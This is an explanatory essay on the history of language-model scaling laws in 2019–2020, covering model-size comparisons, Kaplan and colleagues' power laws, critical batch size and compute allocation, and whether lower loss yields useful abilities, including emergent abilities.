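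Stopping the run early may have made the result worse. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, during which the loss drops further. Microsoft planned this reduction over 500,000 steps but stopped training after 300,000, when the rate was still about a third of its maximum.

The post also reports that in practical tests, Turing-NLG outperformed Microsoft's previous system after fine-tuning on a few thousand question-and-answer examples, though the previous system had been trained on the whole set several times. Microsoft concluded that a larger pretrained model saves money on labelled examples. But the previous system was an LSTM, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and pretraining.

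| Models | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training text | Measurement across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 0.117, 0.345, 0.762, 1.5 | WebText, 40 GB | WikiText-103 perplexity: 37.50, 26.37, 22.05, 17.48 |
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | September 2019 | 0.355, 2.5, 8.3 | Web text, news, stories and Wikipedia, 174 GB | WikiText-103 perplexity: 19.31, 12.76, 10.81 |
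| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 0.06, 0.22, 0.77, 2.8, 11 | Filtered web pages, about 750 GB | SuperGLUE score: 63.3, 76.2, 82.3, 86.4, 88.9 |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 | Same type as NVIDIA's | WikiText-103 perplexity: 10.21, against NVIDIA's 10.81 |

### A larger BERT that did worse

In September 2019, however, *ALBERT* (2019), a paper by a team at Google, reported that a larger model had done worse than smaller ones. The paper is mainly about making BERT smaller, but the team also trained a much larger version, BERT-xlarge, for comparison. Unlike GPT-2, BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Averaged over five tests, the version with 108 million parameters scored 82.3, the one with 334 million scored 85.2, and BERT-xlarge, with 1.27 billion, scored 76.6. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school examinations, the 334-million-parameter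 version scored 73.9% and BERT-xlarge scored 54.3%.

The ALBERT team saw no obvious sign that BERT-xlarge was overfitted, meaning that it did well on its training text but badly on new text. They concluded instead that a model of this kind is harder to train. They had also used the same batch size and learning rate for every model, whereas OpenAI tuned the learning rate for each size.

The team's solution was to have all layers share one set of parameters, which saves memory but does not reduce computation. Their best model had only 235 million parameters and averaged 88.7, but it was four times as wide as BERT-large and processed training text about three times more slowly. It performed better than BERT-large but used more computation per token, so its result does not prove that size was unnecessary. When both models trained for about the same number of hours, its lead narrowed to 1.5 points.

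NVIDIA traced the degradation to a detail of the architecture. Transformers use layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard range. If x is the input to a block of the network and f is the block's computation, BERT applies the rescaling after adding the two together:

output = norm(x + f(x))

NVIDIA moved it inside the block:

output = x + f(norm(x))

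In the first arrangement, each block rescales everything that passes through the network, including the corrections that travel backwards during training. In the second, x reaches the next block unchanged, which gives those corrections a direct path through even a very deep network. According to *Megatron-LM*, the original arrangement worked at 336 million parameters but became unstable in larger models, while the new one trained stably and reached a lower loss. With the new arrangement, the accuracy of BERT-style models on RACE rose from 83.0% at 336 million parameters to 87.3% at 1.3 billion and 89.5% at 3.9 billion.

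NVIDIA compared the two arrangements directly only up to 752 million parameters, and its models also differed from BERT-xlarge in training text and settings, so other factors may have contributed to the original failure. Still, the repair shows that the drop at 1.27 billion parameters was not a general limit on model size. GPT-2 had avoided the problem because OpenAI had already moved the normalization to the input of each block, and T5 made the same change. Both models relied on this design choice, but neither paper measured how much it helped.

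### How independent the results were

Four large companies or laboratories reported that bigger models did better, but their projects overlapped, so the reports count as fewer than four independent confirmations. NVIDIA copied GPT-2's design and cited its success as a reason for going further. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG in collaboration with NVIDIA, using NVIDIA's software and settings and the same type of text. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's projects therefore amount to one series of four model sizes for testing whether loss keeps falling, with the largest model trained by a different team.

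T5 was a more independent check because it used different chips, architecture, training objective and text. It still improved with size, so the effect could not be a peculiarity of GPT-2's design. However, two members of the T5 team, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, had also worked on Baidu's earlier research on learning curves. T5's scores were also measured after fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about zero-shot performance, which OpenAI hoped to improve, and no direct evidence about loss on ordinary text.

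Differences in training could also be mistaken for differences in size. In *RoBERTa*, a 2019 study, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington repeated BERT's pretraining with more text and better settings. They found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained" and could match or exceed every model published after it. In the ALBERT team's comparison, BERT-large scored 72.0% on RACE and RoBERTa, which is about the same size, scored 83.2%. That 11-point gain is larger than the 6.5 points NVIDIA gained by making its own BERT more than ten times as large. A chart of record scores against parameter counts, with each model from a different laboratory, would have mixed the effects of training and size.

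Comparisons within a single family avoid most of this, because one team trained every model on the same text, and their results are more consistent. Loss or average score improved with each increase in size in the GPT-2, Megatron-LM and T5 families, and in BERT once NVIDIA had moved the normalization. Scores on individual tasks improved less regularly, as T5's Romanian results show. Published results may also overrepresent successes, since a laboratory has more reason to announce a record than a disappointing large model. BERT-xlarge, for example, became public only because a paper about something else used it as a baseline.

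### From 17 billion parameters to 175 billion

GPT-3 has about ten times the parameters of Turing-NLG. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, Turing-NLG took about 190 petaflop/s-days and the largest T5 model about 400. The T5 estimate counts half the model's parameters for each token, because a token passes through only the encoder or the decoder. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 19 times as much as Turing-NLG and 9 times as much as T5.

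Predictions for a model ten times larger depended on which earlier results were extrapolated. A power law through GPT-2's smallest and largest models predicts a WikiText-103 perplexity of 9.9 at 17 billion parameters. Microsoft measured 10.21 at that size, though the agreement is partly luck because the training text differed. The same power law predicts 6.4 at 175 billion parameters. Across the NVIDIA and Microsoft models, however, the reduction in loss per doubling of size had shrunk from 5.2% to 3.8% to 2.3%. Starting from Microsoft's result and holding the reduction at 2.3% gives a perplexity of 8.6 at 175 billion parameters. Extending the decline instead would have suggested almost no improvement after another doubling or two. Short training, an unfinished learning-rate schedule or a real lower limit on the loss could each have produced the same three percentages.

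The fine-tuned benchmarks could not settle the question either. T5 was within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE, which left little room to measure further improvement. Zero-shot translation, summarization and question answering had plenty of room for improvement, but the published comparisons across model sizes stopped at GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA did not report results on these tasks, Google fine-tuned its models before testing them, and Microsoft showed examples of questions answered without a source passage but did not compare them with a smaller model's answers. OpenAI's bet depended most on these zero-shot abilities, and OpenAI had to extrapolate them across a more than 100-fold increase in model size.

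BERT-xlarge had also shown that a design that works well at one size can fail at four times that size, for a reason nobody had identified beforehand. Another such fault could have appeared between 17 and 175 billion parameters. The uncertainty about the slope was easier to reduce. That required training many models of different sizes on the same text for different lengths of time, but most of them could be small.

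## The scaling laws OpenAI measured in 2020

The model families of 2019 had between three and five sizes each, too few to establish how fast loss falls as models grow. On 23 January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a much denser set of measurements. They trained transformers, many of them far smaller than GPT-2, on one collection of text and varied model size, amount of text and length of training separately.

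### Models and training text

The team trained its models on WebText2, which extends GPT-2's training text with pages that Reddit users linked to between January and October 2018. It holds 20.3 million documents and 96 gigabytes of text, more than twice as much as the original. They set aside 660 million tokens for measuring loss. To study the effect of the amount of data, they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

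The smallest model had 768 parameters, not counting embeddings, in a single layer of width 8. The largest had 1.5 billion, like GPT-2. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps with a batch of 524,288 tokens at each step, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the text. A run of that length with the largest model takes about 14 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 0.4% of what GPT-3 took.

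### Three power laws

Each of the main fits describes how loss falls when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For model size, Kaplan and colleagues trained the models on the full text nearly to convergence, the point where more training barely lowers the loss. For data, they trained one model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached with a given number of operations, then corrected the operation count for batch size.

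| Scarce resource | Loss in nats per token | Range of the fit | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Six orders of magnitude | 16% lower loss |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Over two orders of magnitude | 20% lower loss |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days (C_min) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 11% lower loss |

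Power laws fit the measurements visibly better than logarithmic curves. The team left one-layer models out of the fits for size and compute, because the step from one layer to two causes a lump in the data. They also left out the largest models, which had not fully converged. Including these models changed the fitted constants only slightly, and the team saw no sign of flattening at the upper end.

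They also fitted one formula to runs in which both model size and data varied:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^0.74 + D_c / D]^0.103

When data is plentiful, the second term vanishes and the law for model size remains. Like the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this one adds a term for limited size to a term for limited data, but it sets no floor on the loss. The team used it to estimate how much text a model needs to keep overfitting from raising the loss by more than 0.02 nats, roughly the random variation between runs. A model with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens, so a model eight times as large needs about five times the text. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which is all of WebText2, and one with 175 billion needs about a trillion.

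Baidu had earlier found the opposite, that data had to grow faster than the model, because the best model size grew as D^0.69. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement without explaining it. The two teams had asked somewhat different questions. Baidu looked for the best model size for a given amount of text, while OpenAI looked for how much text a given model needed to avoid overfitting. Still, anyone planning a large training run in early 2020 could find published support for growing either the model or the data faster.

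### Model shape, LSTMs and other kinds of text

A forecast based on N alone is useful only if other design choices matter little. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by holding N fixed while changing a model's depth, its width or the number of parallel units in its attention mechanism. Loss varied by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of GPT-2's, though GPT-2 was much deeper and narrower.

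A 3% difference in loss matters more than it sounds, because under the size law, lowering the loss by that much takes about 50% more parameters. But a 50% increase is small compared with the hundredfold increases that laboratories were considering. A team building a much larger model could therefore choose a shape that suited its chips with little increase in loss.

This regularity appears only if N excludes the embedding parameters. Models with different numbers of layers then fall on the same curve, except those with fewer than two layers or an extreme ratio of depth to width. When the team counted the embeddings, the curve also depended on the number of layers.

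A model's architecture mattered more than its shape. The team trained LSTMs on the same text and found that they predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens because transformers made better use of a long context. The gain from switching to transformers also seems to grow with scale, rather than staying fixed as Baidu's parallel curves had suggested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

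The models were trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages popular on Reddit, but Kaplan and colleagues also measured their loss on other text, including books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. As the models grew, loss on this other text fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. A model's loss on other text depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2, not on how long it had trained or how many layers it had. The larger models' gains were therefore not limited to the kind of pages they were trained on.

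### Critical batch size

The compute law in the table relies on a correction that members of the same team had worked out a year earlier. At each training step, a program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter. It averages the gradient over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient over all the data. If the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch allows nearly twice as much progress per step. Doubling a very large batch wastes compute because the estimate is already accurate.

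McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated where one case gives way to the other. With the best possible step size, the progress from one step with batch size B is

progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across individual examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When B equals B_noise, a step achieves half the maximum progress. For a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

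(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of training steps, which requires very large batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of training examples, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples, which is a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

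The derivation makes several simplifications, so McCandlish and colleagues tested it by training networks at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for one that played the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, though the Dota figure was only a lower bound. The noise scale, which is easy to measure, generally predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during training. In LSTM language models, it depended on the loss a model had reached and not directly on the model's size.

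This result mattered in practice because a larger useful batch can occupy more chips at once. OpenAI inferred in *How AI training scales* (2018) that future, more powerful models would be easier to train in parallel. Its only evidence for language came from one family of single-layer LSTMs.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the measurement on transformers of two sizes and obtained

B_crit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens

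where L is the loss. The critical batch size doubles with every 13% fall in loss. Their standard batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore right for a loss of about 3.5 nats, too large for weaker models and smaller than necessary for stronger ones. To compare models fairly, they estimated the compute that each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

This correction divides the measured compute by about 6.6 at a loss of 5 nats, but by only 1.5 at 3 nats. It therefore shifts small, weak models much further than large, strong ones, which makes the line less steep and lowers the exponent for compute from 0.057 to 0.050.

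*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) later reported that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of model size when data grows along with the model. That result alone cannot show whether model size or data is responsible. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately and found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, not on model size. They also found that it follows a power law in the loss only when model size, or the ratio of tokens to parameters, stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues' formula was a fair summary of their own runs but is less reliable for much larger ones, and they had expressed little confidence in it far outside the range they measured.

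### Dividing a compute budget

The size law assumes nearly complete training, which a laboratory with a fixed budget may not want to pay for. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after a limited number of steps:

L(N, S_min) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

Here S_min is the number of steps the run would have taken with very large batches. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training continued indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. The team fitted the formula to every point in the training runs after warmup, including points where the learning rate was still high, a choice that later proved important.

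Compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. With compute fixed, a larger model lowers the first term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the second. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise:

0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term)

Training should therefore stop while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained until the loss was much closer to that value, perhaps within 2%. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with this practice, stopping at 10% reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, about an eighth as many steps and 65% less compute.

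The growth rates follow from the fixed ratio between the two terms. To lower the total loss by 10%, a laboratory has to lower both terms by 10%. This takes about four times the parameters, because the exponent for size is so small, but only 15% more steps. The critical batch size grows by about 65%. Multiplying the three factors gives 7.6 times the compute, with most of the increase going into model size, so N grows as about C^0.68. The paper gives 0.71 for this calculation because of different rounding.

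The team also read the answer directly from its runs by finding the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave the rule for which the paper became known:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a laboratory should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens should go into larger batches, since the number of steps grows by only about 7%. A laboratory with enough chips could therefore use far more compute without training for many more steps.

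The formula and the direct reading agree fairly well, which shows that the formula describes the training runs. But because both come from the same runs, their agreement would not expose a fault in how the team conducted them. The only outside comparison was Google's T5 experiment with four times the compute. For that budget, the rule gives a model 2.8 times as large and 1.5 times as many tokens, which lies between the two options Google had found nearly equal.

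According to the fitted formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A moderate error in model size therefore requires little extra compute, but the optimal size is also hard to locate because loss changes so little around it. An error in the exponent also causes a larger error in model size the further the formula is extrapolated. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the exponents from DeepMind's 2022 study as 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for data. When compute increases a thousandfold, the model sizes given by the 2020 and 2022 rules differ by a factor of about five.

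According to the paper's constants, a model trained at the critical batch size with a compute budget like GPT-3's should have roughly 300 billion parameters and train on roughly 150 billion tokens. GPT-3 was smaller and trained on twice as much text.

### Extending the size law to 175 billion parameters

A reader of the paper could have forecast the loss of a model of GPT-3's size with simple arithmetic. Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 117, and 117^−0.076 is 0.70, so the law for model size predicts a 30% lower loss. The predicted loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60 nats per token, which halves the perplexity from 10 to 5. This assumes ample text and nearly complete training. The compute law, which allows for stopping early, predicts about 1.8 nats per token for GPT-3's compute budget.

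Kaplan and colleagues had measured the effect of model size over about six orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 lay two orders beyond that range. Extending their line to GPT-3 meant lengthening it by only a third on a logarithmic axis. This was a long extrapolation, but shorter than earlier ones. Baidu's line for data would have had to be extended much further.

However, the measurements stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, and the shrinking gains at NVIDIA and Microsoft were in larger models. For models of those sizes, all trained for 300,000 steps, the formula for limited training gives reductions in loss of about 4.9%, 4.2% and 3.9% per doubling of size, compared with measured reductions of 5.2%, 3.8% and 2.3%. So even if the size law held perfectly, a fixed training length would have caused some of the decline, but not all of it.

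The team's rule of thumb for setting the learning rate could not be used for a model that large, because it gives a negative number above about 12 billion parameters. The team also forecast only loss, and left the link between loss and performance on language tasks to future research.

### The conflict between the compute law and the data law

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. Under the allocation rule, the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27. Under the data law, the lowest loss any model can reach with D tokens falls as D^−0.095. Together, these imply that the lowest loss possible on the recommended amount of data falls as C^−0.026, an exponent the paper rounds to −0.03. But the compute law has loss falling faster, as C^−0.050, so it eventually predicts a loss lower than any model could achieve with that much text.

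They put the crossing at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. At least one of the laws had to fail by that point. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. The paper describes the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3 came within a factor of ten of it in both compute and parameters.

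The paper's rule for avoiding overfitting shows the same tension. Under that rule, data must grow as N^0.74, or C^0.54, an exponent twice the one in the allocation rule. Together, the two rules imply that compute-efficient training would eventually overfit even if the model processed each token only once, which is hard to make sense of.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing marks the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They offered no independent evidence for this, and an error in one of the exponents would explain the conflict just as well. If data grows as C^0.51, as the later study found, the limit set by the data falls as C^−0.048. This is almost the same rate as in the compute law, so the conflict nearly disappears.

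No theory explained the scaling laws, though one might have shown which law would fail first. In their list of caveats, Kaplan and colleagues wrote of the laws that, without a theory, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They called the laws for model size and compute "especially mysterious".

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, after GPT-3, much of the same team tested whether the laws were peculiar to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, video frame by frame, images together with their captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. In most cases, the loss followed a power law with a floor:

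L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is model size or compute and L∞ is the irreducible loss. A selection of their fits shows how much the domains differed:

| Domain | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for best size at a given compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | None found | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
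| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

With tiny images, the team could follow the loss curve almost to its floor. A model with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor of 602 nats. The loss above the floor kept falling as a power law even when very little of it remained, which is good evidence that a power law with a floor is the right form, at least for images. For language, the team could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor even with GPT-3's results, so they still did not know where the curve would flatten.

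Larger models were still useful as the loss approached its floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to recognize objects, and the error rate kept falling with model size after the loss on image prediction had begun to level off. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those they were trained on, but only because their training loss was lower. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

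The best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain. This agreement supported the allocation rule less than it seemed to, because a weakness common to the estimation methods could have produced similar exponents everywhere. Henighan and colleagues took the exponent for language straight from the earlier paper and estimated the others in a similar way, from the lowest losses along training curves, without applying the correction for batch size. They also warned that they had not yet trained models in the regime where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

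Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict between compute and data in their image models and proposed an explanation. During a model's first pass over the text, its loss cannot fall below what the data law predicts for the tokens processed so far. Small models stay well above this limit because they learn only part of what they could from each token. Larger models learn more from each token, so their loss comes closer to the limit. Until the loss reaches it, extra compute is better used on a larger model. After that, only more data helps, and the loss should then follow the slower data law. They had not tested this hypothesis, but they concluded that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

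A blog post called *the scaling inconsistency* argued that data would soon replace model size as the main constraint on language models, because GPT-3's training curve already lay close to the estimated limit. It also doubted that text alone could take models much further, on the belief that Common Crawl held only 410 billion tokens. But that was only the portion OpenAI kept after filtering. Google's T5 team had obtained 750 gigabytes, or about 180 billion tokens at WebText2's ratio of tokens to bytes, from a single month of the archive.

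## Whether lower loss would bring useful abilities

The scaling laws forecast how well a larger model would predict the next token, but people value models for tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing. In early 2020 little evidence connected the two. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether "continued improvement on the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They compared the smooth improvement in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't show the particular technologies behind it. Of the five claims behind the scaling bet, the claim that lower loss would bring useful abilities had the least support, and it rested more on argument than on measurement.

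### The argument from prediction to ability

The argument has three steps:

1. Text records the products of human knowledge and thought, so predicting it as well as possible takes the facts, grammar and reasoning that produced it.
2. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the abilities it still lacks.
3. Training that keeps lowering the loss will therefore produce those abilities.

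In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues hypothesized that a model learns tasks because they help it predict text. OpenAI repeated this hypothesis a year later for GPT-2. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why internet text in particular might have this effect. Such text contains the results of political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts, so a model that predicts it better is also a better model of those results.

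A perfect predictor would almost certainly need such abilities. After "4,817 + 2,395 =", the correct sum is usually the likeliest continuation, and a model needs some way of adding to reliably predict the answers to sums it has never seen. But text also contains mistakes, and a perfect predictor would reproduce them as often as people make them. It would also learn only what can be inferred from its training text, and some critics denied that text alone could teach meaning. Real models are far from perfect and can lower their loss by simpler methods. GPT-2, for instance, often answered "who" questions with any name from the document.

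The avoidable loss also has several sources, including missing facts, faulty arithmetic and unlearned quirks of particular websites. Kaplan and colleagues nevertheless gave a reason to take small improvements seriously. Adding random tokens to every text would raise the loss by an amount that no model could remove, and only the distance above that floor would be informative. Their laws put the loss at about 2.3 nats per token for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.8 for GPT-3's compute budget, a fall of 22%. If the floor were 1.7 nats, their rough guess, the distance above it would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, or by 83%. But nobody knew where the floor was, or how much of the 0.6 nats was related to useful abilities.

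The weakest step is the last one, because a small average gain need not fall on the tokens that matter. The average loss is a weighted sum over different kinds of token:

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₖLₖ

where f is the share of tokens of each kind and L is the average loss on them. The total can fall while some of the terms stay the same or rise. Doubling a model's size lowers a loss of 2.3 nats by about 0.12, and that entire gain could come from slightly better predictions of common words. Conversely, a model could master arithmetic and lower its average loss by only 0.0005 nats if answers to sums are rare enough. Two training runs of the same model can differ by about 40 times as much through chance alone.

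Gradient descent follows the same weighted sum, so it gives rare kinds of token little weight. A defender of the argument can reply that once a model has learned the common patterns, they contribute less to the gradient, and rarer patterns make up a growing share of what is left to learn. This makes it plausible that rare abilities will eventually appear, but it doesn't predict their order or the model size required. It also suggests that abilities useful for many tokens, such as recognizing the mood or topic of a text, should appear early. The evidence available by 2020 came mostly from abilities of this kind.

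### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI had an early example of an ability that emerged from prediction alone. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model had a single layer of 4,096 units and predicted the text one byte (usually one character) at a time. Training took about a month on four GPUs and used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

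The team then trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative text, using the values of the 4,096 units as input. It was 91.8% accurate on sentences from film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result.

One unit accounted for most of this ability. On a set of longer IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the team held the unit at a positive or negative value, the reviews the model generated mostly changed to match. The likely explanation, which fits the argument well, is that whether a reviewer is pleased affects the wording of the whole review, so tracking it improves many predictions.

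However, the team had chosen training text that resembled the task, and the ability did not extend far beyond it. On reviews of businesses from the website Yelp, using 10,000 times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The final accuracy of 95.22% was slightly below that of a linear classifier based on short word sequences. The model also did worse than an earlier one trained on novels at judging whether two sentences from descriptions of images and videos had related meanings. The experiment centred on one large model, so it showed that prediction can produce an ability but not that a lower loss would produce more of it.

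### GPT-1's scores during training

The 2018 paper on the first GPT model came closer to testing that relation. The team trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. At intervals during training, they tested it on four tasks without fine-tuning, using rules that turned its token probabilities into answers:

- **Grammar.** The model's average log-probability for a sentence had to exceed a threshold for the sentence to count as acceptable.
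- **Sentiment.** The team added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability.
- **Reading comprehension.** They chose the answer with the highest average log-probability, given the document and the question.
- **Ambiguous pronouns.** They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

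Scores on these tasks rose steadily during training. The model, the text and the rules stayed the same, so the improvement had to come from further training on prediction. Before GPT-2, this was the most direct evidence for the argument.

But the paper plots the scores against training steps, not loss, and rescales them so that zero is a random guess and one is the best existing system. Without a table of the raw scores, a reader could not work out how much a given fall in loss had improved the model's abilities. The experiment also followed one model through training, whereas scaling up meant training much larger models. The GPT-2 paper compared four model sizes a year later, and the results varied widely between tasks.

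A second experiment in the paper showed that pretraining helped with some tasks much more than others. Radford and colleagues trained the same architecture on each labelled task, with and without first pretraining it on books. Pretraining raised the average score from 59.9 to 74.7. The score for judging how similar two sentences are rose from 30.9 to 82.0, but the score on one test of whether a sentence follows from another rose only from 53.8 to 56.0.

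### Meena and human ratings of conversation

In January 2020, the month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, researchers at Google compared loss directly with human judgements. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. They trained many versions that differed in number of layers, length of training and architecture, and measured the perplexity of each.

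Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The overall score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. Specificity matters because a program that answered only "I don't know" or "ok" was judged sensible 70% of the time but never specific, which gave it a score of 35%.

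Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the score in free conversations, with at least 700 rated replies per version, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. This surprised the team, because earlier studies had found that automatic measures agreed poorly with human ratings of dialogue. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, compared with 56% for the best of the other chatbots and 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach the human score.

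Meena was the best evidence yet that lower loss makes a model more useful to people, but the team noted that the trend might not continue at lower perplexities. The team also raised the score from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human score, by adjusting how the program selected words and blocking repeated replies, neither of which changed the model or its perplexity.

The score also covered only part of what makes a model useful. Nearly every word of a reply affects whether it makes sense, so this quality should follow the average loss closely. Adiwardana and colleagues listed arithmetic and difficult factual questions among the gaps in their fixed set of openings. The correlation therefore did not test whether lower loss would bring abilities that depend on a few rare tokens, which was the weakest step of the argument.

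### What small models could have revealed

In 2020, a team could have run a broader test with little extra compute by plotting models' scores on dozens of tasks against their loss. Kaplan and colleagues already had trained models of many sizes, and running a finished model on a few thousand test questions takes far less compute than training it. The plot would probably have shown steady improvement on many tasks, but it would have missed some important abilities.

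Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, collected three examples from published results:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3 family) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters | 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
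| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% of generated programs correct at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

They explained how such jumps can occur while the loss falls smoothly. Any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly without noticeably changing the average loss. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. They added that an ability may go unnoticed until someone gives the model the right input, so even a long list of tests would be incomplete.

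Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI, did not think this was a reason to doubt that larger models would be more useful. Lower loss tended to go with better performance on average, and they argued that this made large investments less risky. A laboratory could expect a larger model to do better on many tasks without knowing which ones. But it might get little warning of an improvement on a particular task, such as addition. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained with about 7% of the compute used for the largest GPT-3 model, and it still got 92% of the three-digit sums wrong.

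### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers came to use the word "emergent" for abilities that are absent in small models and appear in large ones. Wei and colleagues documented many cases in 2022 (recounted in Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). If small models all do no better than guessing, their scores can't be used to predict how larger models will perform. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jump in ability often depends on how the researcher scores the answers.

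A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an answer has three digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p³. If p rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, much like the GPT-3 results for addition. A researcher who counted only correct answers would have seen almost no progress between the first two models, even though the share of correct digits had more than doubled.

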